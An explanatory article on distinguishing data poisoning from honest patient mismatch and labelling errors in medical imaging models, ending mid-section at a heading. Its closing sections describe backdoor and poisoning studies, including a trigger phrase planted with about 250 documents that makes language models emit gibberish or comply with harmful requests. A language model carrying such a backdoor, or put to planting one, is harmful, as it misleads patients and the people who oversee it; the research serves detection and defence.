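# Telling data poisoning from patient mismatch in medical machine learning

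## Three reasons why medical training data can look wrong

Medical machine learning uses computer programs that learn from patient records to help with tasks such as diagnosis. Developers collect thousands of past cases, each pairing an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An algorithm then adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs agree with most of the labels, so the model tends to reproduce anything odd about the cases.

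Suppose a developer notices that one batch of X-rays shows far less disease than the others. Someone may have tampered with the batch, which security researchers call data poisoning. The batch may instead come from a different kind of patient, or someone may have made an ordinary mistake. The cause matters because accusing a hospital of tampering when it merely treats children would be unfair, and throwing out its X-rays could leave the model with hardly any X-rays of children to train on.

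### The data behind a medical model

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use "development data" for all the labelled cases that a team has in the lab. The team splits these into training, validation and test sets. It uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, it uses the validation set to check that the model isn't merely memorising quirks of the training cases. It leaves the test set untouched until training is over, then uses it to estimate how well the model performs on new cases. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls the validation set "tuning data" because "validation" already has a legal definition in its rules.

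Deployment data arrive later, from new patients in a real clinic. Teams usually treat the test score as a forecast of how the model will perform there, but Castro and colleagues warn that this forecast often fails because the clinic's data differ from the lab's. A simpler problem arises when a team draws all its datasets from one pool, because a fault in the pool will also be in the test set and the score can still look fine.

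Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the model misses, or one minus the sensitivity. If a test set has 200 pneumonia cases and 800 others, and the model flags 170 of the 200 and clears 720 of the 800, its sensitivity is 85%, its false negative rate is 15% and its specificity is 90%. If 20 of the 200 pneumonia patients are children and the model misses 12 of them, the false negative rate is 60% for children and 10% for everyone else, a difference that the overall rate of 15% doesn't show.

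All of this also depends on the labels being right. The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing a patient's true condition. If the test labels come from a weaker method, a model's correct predictions can be counted as errors.

### Different patients, or different labels

Statisticians describe a dataset as a number of draws from a joint distribution, written P(X,Y). X is the input, Y is the label, and P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination, for instance a hazy right lung together with the label "pneumonia". Distribution shift means that the P(X,Y) behind one set of data differs from the P(X,Y) behind another. It helps to break the joint distribution into factors, which one can do in two ways:

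P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input given the label. The types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, give the example of a model trained on the health records of young, healthy people and then used for older, sicker ones. This is covariate shift if a 70-year-old with a given set of results has the same risk in both populations, and one population just has more 70-year-olds. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also lists differences in scanners and in how staff take the images as causes.

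Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the disease is, while P(X|Y), how the disease appears in the data, stays the same. Suppose a model is trained on a geriatric ward where 20% of patients have pneumonia, then used in a student clinic where 5% do. In both places, a certain haze shows up in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Two thirds of the ward patients with the haze have pneumonia, but only 30% of the clinic patients with it do. A model that still used the ward's probabilities in the clinic would raise too many false alarms.

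*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) held constant. This seems to be a slip, because P(Y|X) fell from two thirds to 30% in the arithmetic above. Castro and colleagues hold P(X|Y) constant, which is the version to use. Roschewitz and colleagues' practical warning that the remedy depends on the type of shift still holds. Adjusting a model's outputs for a new prevalence can make the model much worse if the images changed rather than the prevalence.

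Concept shift is a change in the diagnosis that a given input implies. The thymus, a gland in the chest that shrinks with age, casts a wide shadow beside the heart in many healthy infants. A similar shadow in a 60-year-old could well be a tumour. Even a carefully trained model will misdiagnose these infants if it learned from adults and receives only the image.

Giving the model the patient's age would probably help, and it would also change how we classify an influx of infants. If age is an input, the influx is a covariate shift, because the right answer for each combination of image and age stays the same. Without age as an input, the same influx changes P(Y|X). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* makes this point more generally: when an unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, a new mix of patients can change how the inputs relate to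 the outcome. It therefore proposes dropping the condition that P(Y|X) stays constant from the definition of covariate shift. The stricter definition is more useful for finding causes, though, because it separates two situations that need different repairs.

Annotation shift happens when people or software assign different labels to the same findings. One hospital's children's radiologists might record faint streaks in a toddler's lungs as bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, while general radiologists elsewhere would write "pneumonia". Castro and colleagues treat this as roughly what machine learning researchers call concept shift, and they see no clear fix unless one knows how the labelling changed. A team may have to relabel part of the data. In *Lecture 10* of an MIT course on machine learning for healthcare, Sontag calls annotation shift "label shift" and gives the example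 of diabetes labels that software derives from records, which may change their meaning over the years. Roschewitz and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in prevalence, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

### Deliberate changes

According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), data poisoning occurs when an adversary controls some of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write insertion as a union. The developer believes that the model is learning from a clean dataset D, but it is learning from D ∪ Dₚ, where Dₚ contains the attacker's additions. Changing the labels but not the images is called label poisoning. Beyond that, it is useful to sort attacks by the attacker's goal.

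Some attackers want to make the model worse for everybody, and they might flip labels to do it. NIST calls this an availability attack, and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call it indiscriminate poisoning. It is the crudest aim, and achieving it through label flipping may require changing a large share of the data. Developers can usually detect the attack because standard performance scores drop a lot.

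Harm to one subgroup is harder to spot because, if the group is small, the overall score hardly changes. Jagielski and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the model to fail on one group, such as pneumonia patients under 20, and to work as before on everyone else. They judge such an attack by its target damage, the errors it causes inside the group, and its collateral damage, the errors it causes outside. An attacker can also aim at a few particular patients, which most authors call targeted poisoning.

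A backdoor is a planted link between a pattern, called the trigger, and an output that the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker could add a small bright square to the corner of some pneumonia X-rays and label them "no pneumonia". The model then learns to label any image with the square "no pneumonia" and behaves normally on the rest. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the later images, because the trigger has to appear in both.

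The documented poisoning cases that NIST lists involve chatbots, spam filters and malware classification services, and none involves a medical model. This is some reason to think that poisoning is rare in medicine, but not a very strong one, because an attack on a small subgroup could succeed without anybody noticing.

### Honest mistakes

Honest data error, a wrong value or label that nobody intended, is easy to find. Large datasets almost always contain some, since no team can have experts reread hundreds of thousands of X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that two big public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, get their labels from software that applies fixed rules to the text of radiologists' reports. Collections also differ in how they record a radiologist's uncertainty. CheXpert has a separate "uncertain" label, while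 ChestX-ray14 often labels uncertain findings as yes or no.

Labelling errors can be concentrated in one age group. The AuntMinnie radiology news article *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a comparison of four labelling tools with three radiologists. The tools made the most errors in patients over 80, at an average rate of 15.8%. A developer who saw only the labels could easily mistake these errors for a real difference in older patients or for a poisoning attack targeting them.

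Human graders make mistakes as well. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* reports a second look at images of the retina on which a model and human graders had disagreed about diabetic eye disease. Of 880 images with a positive label, 560 turned out to be negative. (These were disputed images, so the error rate in the whole dataset should be much lower.)

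Patients' ages can also be missing or look wrong. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) found that one chest X-ray dataset had no age for 68% of the observations, and many recorded ages that were either 0 or far above 100. The very high ages are clearly wrong, but a 0 could belong to a newborn or to a form that nobody filled in.

### Why the explanations overlap

Shift is a difference between two distributions, so describing it requires two sets of data but no claim about anyone's motives. Whether data is poisoned depends on how it was produced. Suppose the labels on 100 X-rays have changed from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia". This is an honest error if a clerk imported the wrong column and poisoning if an insider did it to sabotage the model, though the files could be identical in both cases.

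Finding a shift doesn't rule out poisoning, because poisoning normally creates one. If a fraction ε of the training data comes from an attacker, the model learns from the mixture (1 − ε) × P_clean + ε × P_poison, which differs from the clean distribution unless the attacker has copied it perfectly. Cinà and colleagues describe poisoning as a violation of the assumption that training data represent the data the model will later be used on. Patient mismatch violates the same assumption. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator of AI* lists systematic and random errors among the causes of shift. An attacker might well prefer to hide altered labels in a batch that was already unusual for innocent reasons.

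Deliberate changes to training data can also be legitimate. Petersen and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes include more patients from minority groups than the clinic will see, so that the model has enough of them to learn from. This is meant to change the model, but it isn't poisoning, because the people responsible for the model chose it and can say so. Poisoning requires an adversary, and an X-ray and its label don't show whether there was one.

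### Hospital C

Suppose a team uses 40,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, to train a model to recognise pneumonia. Several hospitals supply 38,000 of them, and Hospital C supplies the other 2,000.

| | Other hospitals | Hospital C | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 38,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Patients under 20 | 5% | 80% | 8.75% |
| Label "pneumonia" | 24.5% | 5% | about 23.5% |

Hospital C looks strange on both counts. It may be a children's hospital whose patients have less pneumonia, and one can calculate whether their ages could account for the whole gap. Its labelling software may mishandle the way children's doctors write reports. Somebody may have changed pneumonia labels to make the model miss sick children. Even the ages may be wrong, if the hospital's system enters a 0 whenever the date of birth is missing. More than one of these could be true. Similar questions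 arise with real datasets. For example, *Apples-to-apples* set out to measure how much of the difference in disease labels between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert is due to age and sex.

Comparing Hospital C with the other hospitals shows whether its batch is unusual for this dataset. Comparing all 40,000 X-rays with the deployment population, meaning the patients on whom the team will use the model, shows whether the dataset suits its purpose. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but they can give different results. If about 9% of the future patients are under 20, the full dataset matches them well on age, even though Hospital C differs from the other hospitals. If the team will use the model at a children's hospital, the 38,000 ordinary-looking X-rays are the poor match. And if 5% of the patients in every hospital's batch had been young, no batch would have stood out on age, but the model would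 be just as unready for children.

A team that looks only at the batch comparison might delete Hospital C's data to be safe. Hospital C supplies 1,600 of the 3,500 patients under 20, so the team would lose nearly half of its young patients, and their share of the training data would fall from 8.75% to 5%.

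## How an honest age mismatch misleads a model

If a team deletes Hospital C's X-rays, it will have few children's X-rays left to train on, and a model trained on few children tends to label normal parts of a child's body as disease. If the team keeps them, and most children in the pooled data have one label while most adults have another, a model can score well by distinguishing children from adults while learning little about the disease. Both problems have occurred with real chest X-rays, without any sign of tampering.

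### When children are missing from the training data

Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran a model built for adults on children's scans without retraining it. All but two of the studies reported worse results in children, generally worst at age 2 or under.

In one of these studies, a program traced the outline of the lungs on chest X-rays, starting from adult lung shapes. The researchers measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the program's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 100%. The program scored 95.4% on adults, 93.8% at ages 11 to 17, 83.2% at ages 2 to 10 and 36.8% below age 2. A teenager's chest is much like an adult's, but an infant has triangular lungs, a high diaphragm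 and a heart that takes up more of the chest.

Another study in the review, of CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images), suggests that models trained on adults do poorly on infants mainly because of the age mismatch, rather than because infants' scans are harder to read. A model that learned to outline organs from adults alone got Dice scores between 7% and 65% at ages 0 to 2, depending on the organ. The same kind of model trained on adults and children together scored at least 79% on every organ in every age group.

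Commercial software can have a milder version of the problem. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool trained on 262,445 chest X-rays of adults. They ran it on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 and compared its output with a radiologist's reading. The AUC, which is the probability that the tool scores a random abnormal X-ray higher than a random normal one (0.5 for guessing), was 0.91 at ages 2 to 6 and 0.96 at ages 7 to 14. Sensitivity was about the same, at 88.1% for the younger children and 86.2% for the older ones. But specificity was 74% for the younger children and 90.3% for the older ones, so the tool did worse on younger children almost entirely because it raised more false alarms.

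A hospital that checked only how often the tool's alarms were right would have missed this, because about 57% were right in both groups. The published percentages imply that roughly 28% of the younger children had a relevant finding, compared with 13% of the older ones. The higher rate in the younger group happened to offset the extra false alarms.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the tool sometimes mistook the thymus for an enlarged heart or a mass, and mistook blood vessels, which stand out more when a child lies on their back, for fluid in the lungs. Both explanations are likely, but the team didn't measure how many false alarms each one caused. They also tried raising the score at which the tool flags an X-ray from 15, the adult setting, to 44.5. Specificity across all the children rose from 82.3% to 92.4%, but sensitivity fell from 87.5% to 80%. They chose the new setting on the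 same children they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse elsewhere.

An earlier study of the same product, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022), shows the thymus problem in a 4-month-old girl. Her X-ray was normal, but the software marked her thymus as a nodule (a small lump) and as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It also flagged the heart of a 3-month-old boy, which spanned half the width of his chest. An adult's heart should span less than half, but up to 60% is normal in a newborn, so this is a small example of concept shift.

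Shin and colleagues ran the software on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under. They then recalculated the results without the enlarged-heart findings, and again without the youngest children.

| What the calculation covers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays and all findings | 67.2% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Without enlarged hearts | 65.4% | 93.9% | 89.5% |
| Without enlarged hearts or children of 2 or under | 86.4% | 97.9% | 96.9% |

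Ignoring enlarged hearts removed some false alarms but didn't help the software find more disease. Leaving out the youngest children made a much larger difference. They accounted for a third of the X-rays and 81.5% of the errors that remained after enlarged hearts were excluded. The software caught only about half of the disease in this group, as calculated from the published figures. So a missing age group can lead to missed disease as well as false alarms.

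The 96.9% is close to the 97–99% accuracy the vendor reports for adults, but it may be too high. The radiologist who set the reference standard saw the software's output before deciding whether to accept it, which makes agreement more likely. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the radiologist read the X-rays separately from the software, which may partly explain why they found lower specificity even in older children.

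The disease itself can also look different in children. Laborie and colleagues' review includes a comparison of two programs that search CT scans for lung nodules, both trained on adults. At a setting that allowed two false alarms per scan, the older program found 83.9% of nodules in adults and 68.4% in children. The newer one, which used deep learning, found more of the nodules in adults (95.5%) but fewer in children (53.1%). Anatomy may have contributed. *Pediatric pulmonary nodules*, another review, shows a blood vessel in a 12-year-old's lung that a detector flagged as a nodule. But the children's nodules were also much smaller, averaging 5.4 mm against 11 mm in adults, and the researchers attributed the difference in detection to size. In another study that Laborie and colleagues reviewed, a commercial detector's sensitivity in adolescents rose from 39% to 68% once the researchers left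 out nodules too small for the software's specifications. An apparent age problem can therefore be largely a size problem, and training on small nodules from adults might help to fix it.

### Why some researchers call these models useful

Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*. They trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of model for images, to recognise pneumonia on about 32,000 X-rays of adults, then tested it on 5,856 X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. The AUC was 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in the children. They consider this encouraging because children's X-rays are scarce, and testing an existing model takes fewer images than training a new one.

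Laborie and colleagues count the same result as a decline. The two readings are compatible because an AUC of 0.82 is much better than guessing but much worse than the result in adults. The model is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't ready for a children's ward. Its accuracy in the children was 75%, and since 73% of them had pneumonia, a program that always answered "pneumonia" would have been almost as accurate.

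The age of the children matters too. One of the two exceptions in Laborie and colleagues' review, a tool that judges thyroid nodules on ultrasound, was tested on patients who were 15.5 years old on average. Agarwal and colleagues left out children under 2, while Shin and colleagues included them. A study of teenagers can easily find that an adult model works well, but this is weak evidence that the model works on babies.

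Some of the decline may have nothing to do with age. Laborie and colleagues point out that the vast majority of models do worse on data from places that didn't supply their training data. If a model does well at the hospital where its developers built it and badly at a children's hospital, the cause could be different scanners. The comparisons by Shin and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues are more convincing because each found a difference between younger and older children at a single hospital. Even at one hospital, younger and older children differ in ways other than age, such as whether they were lying down.

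### When age stands in for the disease

The Guangzhou X-rays also ended up in many COVID-19 datasets. In 2020, researchers wanted models that could tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia and from healthy lungs. They had few COVID-19 X-rays, mostly of adults, and needed other images for comparison. The Guangzhou collection was public and had labels for both pneumonia and normal lungs.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) examined 61 papers on COVID-19 models in detail. Sixteen used the Guangzhou collection as a control group, commonly without mentioning that the patients were between one and five years old. Roberts and colleagues warn that a model trained on these children and on adults with COVID-19 will probably score too well because it is "merely detecting children vs. adults". The 2021 journal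 version covers 62 papers. Both versions conclude that none of the models was of potential clinical use, though children's images were only one of many reasons.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every COVID-19 patient in the data is an adult and everyone else is a child. The rule "adults have COVID-19" then classifies every patient correctly. Training adjusts a model towards whatever separates the labels, and skeleton size is a far clearer signal than a faint haze in the lungs. In a clinic for adults, the same rule would flag every patient, so its specificity would drop from 100% to zero. The rule would also miss every child with COVID-19.

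A test set drawn from the same pool as the training data can't expose this. Of the 37 deep learning papers that Roberts and colleagues examined, 29 included no test on outside data and 26 didn't report the demographics of their training and test sets. One paper in the review claimed an outside test, but the "outside" dataset contained the images used for training.

Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, came across the problem while building their own model. They used a popular public database with 1,341 normal X-rays, 1,345 of viral pneumonia and 219 of COVID-19. Their first model was 91% accurate. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's output, showed that it relied heavily on the letter "R" that radiographers place on some X-rays to mark the patient's right side.

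To remove such distractions, Pfeuffer and colleagues paid crowdworkers to outline the lungs, throat and torso on nearly 3,000 images. They trained a second model with a penalty for using anything outside these areas, and its accuracy rose to 94.5%. They then reviewed the new heat maps with four physicians, who wondered why some of the maps highlighted the area around the shoulders.

The highlighted areas matched places where children's bones are still growing, such as the top of the upper arm bone, which hasn't yet fused with the shaft. Bone growth has nothing to do with pneumonia, so the team checked where the images came from. All the normal and viral pneumonia X-rays were of children, from the Guangzhou collection, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. The computer scientists had seen the same heat maps and hadn't noticed anything odd about the shoulders.

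Pfeuffer and colleagues then replaced the children's images with normal and pneumonia X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and accuracy fell to 67.2%. This drop of 27 percentage points can't be attributed to age alone. Only 219 of the original 2,905 images showed COVID-19, and age couldn't help the model separate healthy children from children with viral pneumonia. A model they trained on the children alone separated these two groups with 93.9% accuracy (possibly helped by having the same patients in the training and test sets). The new task was also harder because the team had fewer images and didn't use the outlines. The heat maps and the make-up of the database are good evidence that the model used age, but the experiment doesn't measure how much this added to its accuracy.

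Matching the patients' ages might not have been enough either. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from X-rays and trained a model on the rest of each image. The model could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and almost 1, and it could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. Age is one of several clues that can reveal an image's source, and if each source supplies a different label, a model can use any of these clues to predict the label.

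A link between age and label can also be accurate. If Hospital C treats children and only 5% of them have pneumonia, a model that links youth to a lower chance of pneumonia is right about those children and should do well on similar ones. The link becomes harmful when it comes from the way the team combined its data and doesn't hold among the patients the model will serve. For example, pneumonia could be far more common among feverish, coughing children in an emergency department than at Hospital C, and the model might miss some of those cases.

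### Signs of an honest mismatch

If a model does badly because it learned from the wrong ages, its errors should follow age and anatomy. They should be most common in the youngest children, become rarer as bodies grow more like adult ones, and involve things like the thymus, the proportions of the heart and growing bones. Poisoning could also produce errors that follow age, because an attacker could mislabel one age group, but the anatomical pattern is harder to fake. If somebody changed pneumonia labels for everyone under 20, the model would probably miss pneumonia in 17-year-olds too, even though their chests look almost like adults'. An attacker who knew enough about children's X-rays could choose labels that imitate this pattern. The lack of a gradual pattern doesn't point to tampering, because a model that has learned to separate children from adults may also change its behaviour abruptly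 with age.

The labels should also hold up when experts reread the images. The 4-month-old girl's X-ray really was normal, and as far as anyone knows, the Guangzhou children with a pneumonia label had pneumonia. Poisoned labels should fail this check if the experts reread enough images. If 1% of Hospital C's 2,000 labels were false, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The experts should work without seeing the original label or any model's output, unlike the radiologist in Shin and colleagues' study. Some labels can't be confirmed from an image alone. Roberts and colleagues note that many public collections let anyone upload COVID-19 X-rays, with no assurance that the patients had tested positive.

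Even a perfect rereading of the X-rays would miss some poisoning. An attacker could add hundreds of genuine, correctly labelled X-rays of healthy children to a dataset so that the model learns to associate youth with "no pneumonia". The result would resemble what happened by accident with COVID-19. Finding wrong labels doesn't prove tampering either, since they may be honest errors.

The third sign is that the source of the data explains the age mix. Pfeuffer and colleagues found that their database's ages were odd because a women and children's hospital had supplied the images. A team could settle this part of the question in an afternoon by asking Hospital C whom it treats. But an insider at a real children's hospital could change pneumonia labels without altering any ages, so a true answer from the hospital wouldn't rule out poisoning.

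## How poisoning can imitate a gap between patient groups

Only 5% of the X-rays from Hospital C are labeled "pneumonia", which could be the true rate among its patients. But the recorded rate would also be 5% if 400 of the 2,000 patients (20%) had pneumonia and an attacker changed 300 of their labels to "no pneumonia", leaving 100. In general, if the true rate in a group is p and an attacker changes a fraction r of the group's pneumonia labels, the recorded rate is (1 − r) × p. A team that only counts labels can't tell a low p from a high r. The team might not check for changed labels at all, because these 300 are only 0.75% of the 40,000 in the training data.

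### An attack on one group's labels

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested how this kind of attack affects a model. They used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a public collection whose labels record whether an X-ray shows pneumonia-like haze. They used about 18,500 images for training, 2,660 for validation and 5,520 for testing, with no patient in more than one set.

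The team defined 17 demographic groups: the two sexes, five age bands, and the ten combinations of sex and age. They attacked one group at a time by changing 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". They picked the labels at random within the group, did not change the images, and repeated each experiment on five different splits of the data. The test labels stayed correct, so the team could measure the real harm.

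They then measured performance separately for the targeted group and for all patients. They used the AUC, the false negative rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of patients cleared by the model who have pneumonia.

When the team changed 75% of the pneumonia labels for patients aged 0 to 20, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in that group, but its overall performance didn't change significantly. The group accounted for 415 of the 5,520 test images, or 7.5%. If pneumonia were equally common at all ages, a 30-percentage-point rise in the group's false negative rate would raise the overall rate by only about two points.

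More surprisingly, the group's own AUC didn't change significantly either. This can happen even in a model that learns the probability of each label perfectly. Suppose that, without poisoning, the model gives a child's X-ray an 80% probability of pneumonia. If an attacker changes half of the pneumonia labels in the child's age group, that probability falls to 40%, and if the attacker changes 75% of them, it falls to 20%. If the model flags everything above 30%, it would still catch this child at the 50% poisoning rate but miss the child at the 75% rate. The AUC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking, and all the children's scores shrink by the same factor, so sick children still rank above healthy ones.

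The ranking should get worse once the attacker changes every pneumonia label in the group, because the model can then learn what pneumonia looks like only from other patients. Consistent with this, the young group's AUC was 0.01 above the overall AUC at the 75% rate and 0.05 below it at 100%.

A truly low rate of pneumonia among the children in the training data would also lower the scores the model gives children. A good AUC with many missed cases in one group is therefore reason to investigate, but either poisoning or patient mismatch could cause it.

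### What the vulnerability score measures

Kulkarni and colleagues summarise each attack with a vulnerability score, written ν (the Greek letter nu). They subtract the overall false negative rate from the group's false negative rate at each level of poisoning, then fit a logistic curve to the result:

f(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

Here r is the fraction of labels changed, α sets the starting level and ν sets how steeply the curve rises. A positive score means the group does worse relative to the overall model as the attacker changes more labels, and a negative score means it does relatively better.

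| Targeted ages | Training images | Score on RSNA | Score on CheXpert | Score on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 1,071 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20–40 | 4,682 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40–60 | 8,149 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60–80 | 4,380 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

On the RSNA images, patients aged 0 to 20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40 to 60 the least. The team set aside patients over 80 because the test set had only 50 images of them.

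The scores probably depend only on whether a group did worse than the overall model, not on how much worse. When the team attacked female patients, the score was 3.91 for female patients and exactly −3.91 for male patients. We would expect this symmetry if the size of the gap didn't count, since one sex is above the overall rate whenever the other is below it. So a score of 3.85 doesn't mean that the attack caused four times as many missed cases as one that scored 0.94.

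If so, a high score means a group reliably went from doing better than the overall model to doing worse as the poisoning increased. A group that was already doing worse before the attack would get a low score however badly the attack hurt it. This may be why the over-80s scored only 0.89 despite a large gap in their false negative rate. The 0.94 for ages 40 to 60 doesn't show they were safe either, since Kulkarni and colleagues report that the attacks reduced performance in every group they targeted.

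With two other model designs, ages 0 to 20 again had the highest score (3.07 and 3.37) and ages 40 to 60 the lowest (1.49 and 1.62). The ranking of the sexes was less stable, with female patients scoring higher under the first design and male patients under the other two.

The evidence is mixed on whether smaller groups are easier to attack. Smaller groups were clearly more vulnerable under two alternative versions of the score that the team tried (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 between size and score), but with the version they adopted, the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant.

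### Why the harm seemed to vanish elsewhere

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the poisoned models on 191,023 images from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC-CXR. The damage generally carried over. An attack on ages 60 to 80, for example, scored almost the same on all three collections. But the attack on ages 0 to 20, which had the highest score of any age band on the RSNA images, scored below zero on both outside collections.

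Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the absence of children from both collections. Their table lists 1,702 CheXpert images and 1,489 MIMIC-CXR images in the 0–20 band, so these patients were presumably about 18 to 20 years old. The model was still poisoned, but the outside tests included no children in whom it could miss pneumonia. A hospital that checked the model on either collection would have found no problem with it in "patients under 20", and might then have used it on toddlers.

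This result also makes poisoning harder to tell from a genuine age mismatch. The attack covered the whole age band, but on the outside collections it seems not to have worsened the model's results for the oldest patients in the band. This is probably because the model receives only the image, and an 18-year-old's chest looks like an adult's. If so, even a crude attack on a whole age band can produce errors that decrease with physical maturity.

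Errors can also spread beyond the group an attacker targets. Attacking boys' labels gave a score of 3.16 for boys and 2.45 for girls, and attacking the 60-to-80 age group gave a score of 1.74 for the 40-to-60 group. So the lack of a sharp boundary between affected and unaffected patients isn't good evidence that a gap arose naturally.

### Whether the attack is undetectable

Kulkarni and colleagues showed that overall performance can hide the attack, but not that the bias is "undetectable", as they call it. They didn't test any detection methods, and they leave defences to future work. They mention a study of a similar attack in which two defences failed but a third had moderate to high success. Their results by age reveal the harm, so a developer who checked results by age might have noticed it.

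The developer would need to choose the comparison carefully, though. The false negative rate for ages 0 to 20 was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate when half of the pneumonia labels were changed, and 5 points above it when 75% were changed. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a team that only checked whether young patients did worse than everyone else could easily have approved both models. The damage is clearer when the group's false negative rate is compared with its rate before the attack. The developer may not have a clean model for this comparison, but an older version of the model or a small set of trusted data could help.

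The developer also needs correct test labels, which Kulkarni and colleagues had. If an attacker changes labels across the whole pool before the team splits it into training and test sets, test labels will be wrong too. Suppose the test set includes 100 children with pneumonia, the attacker changes 75 of their labels at random, and the model misses 40 of the 100. About 10 of the missed children will be among the 25 who still have a pneumonia label. The measured false negative rate is still around 40%, so the team can see the harm, but it has only 25 children to estimate the rate from and counts about 10 missed cases instead of 40. If the attacker changes all 100 labels, the team can't calculate a false negative rate for children.

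None of this works if the dataset doesn't record age. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that missing demographic information can prevent a team from finding this kind of bias.

### Backdoors in health records and medical text

Testing by subgroup is much less useful against a backdoor, because the harm appears only when the trigger is present. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor triggered by a particular pattern of missing values in hospital records. The models they attacked use 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, from the first 48 hours to predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. Staff can't measure everything every hour, so on average 57% of the entries are missing. Software fills in the gaps, and many models also receive a "mask" that records which values are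 real.

Joe and colleagues tested four models and measured their performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds the patients who die without flagging too many others. Random guessing would score 0.115. With 2% of the training records poisoned, the score on records with the trigger fell by up to 0.45, to below random guessing. On ordinary records it fell by only about 0.01 on average, so a normal test would probably have missed the attack.

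The attack could also target a patient group, in this case people who weighed more than 80 kg. At first it affected lighter patients as well. Also adding the trigger to some lighter patients' training records, while keeping the correct labels, made the attack more selective.

Missing values differ between hospitals and patient groups for innocent reasons, so a planted pattern of missing values could look like a ward's normal record-keeping. Joe and colleagues argue that human inspectors would be unlikely to notice it, but they base this on the calculated similarity between the planted and natural patterns, not on a test with inspectors. The attack works poorly on models that don't use the mask marking which values are missing. As with any backdoor, the attacker also needs access to later patients' records.

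Language models can also learn false medical claims from their training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes a simulated attack in which Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system whose researchers led the work, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. Common medical benchmarks didn't distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. A screening method that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because the attack was simulated, it isn't evidence that anyone has corrupted a commercial chatbot.

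An attacker may need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text. They planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

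Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. These behaviours are narrow, and none is medical. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team didn't test whether backdoors planted early survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

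### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice?

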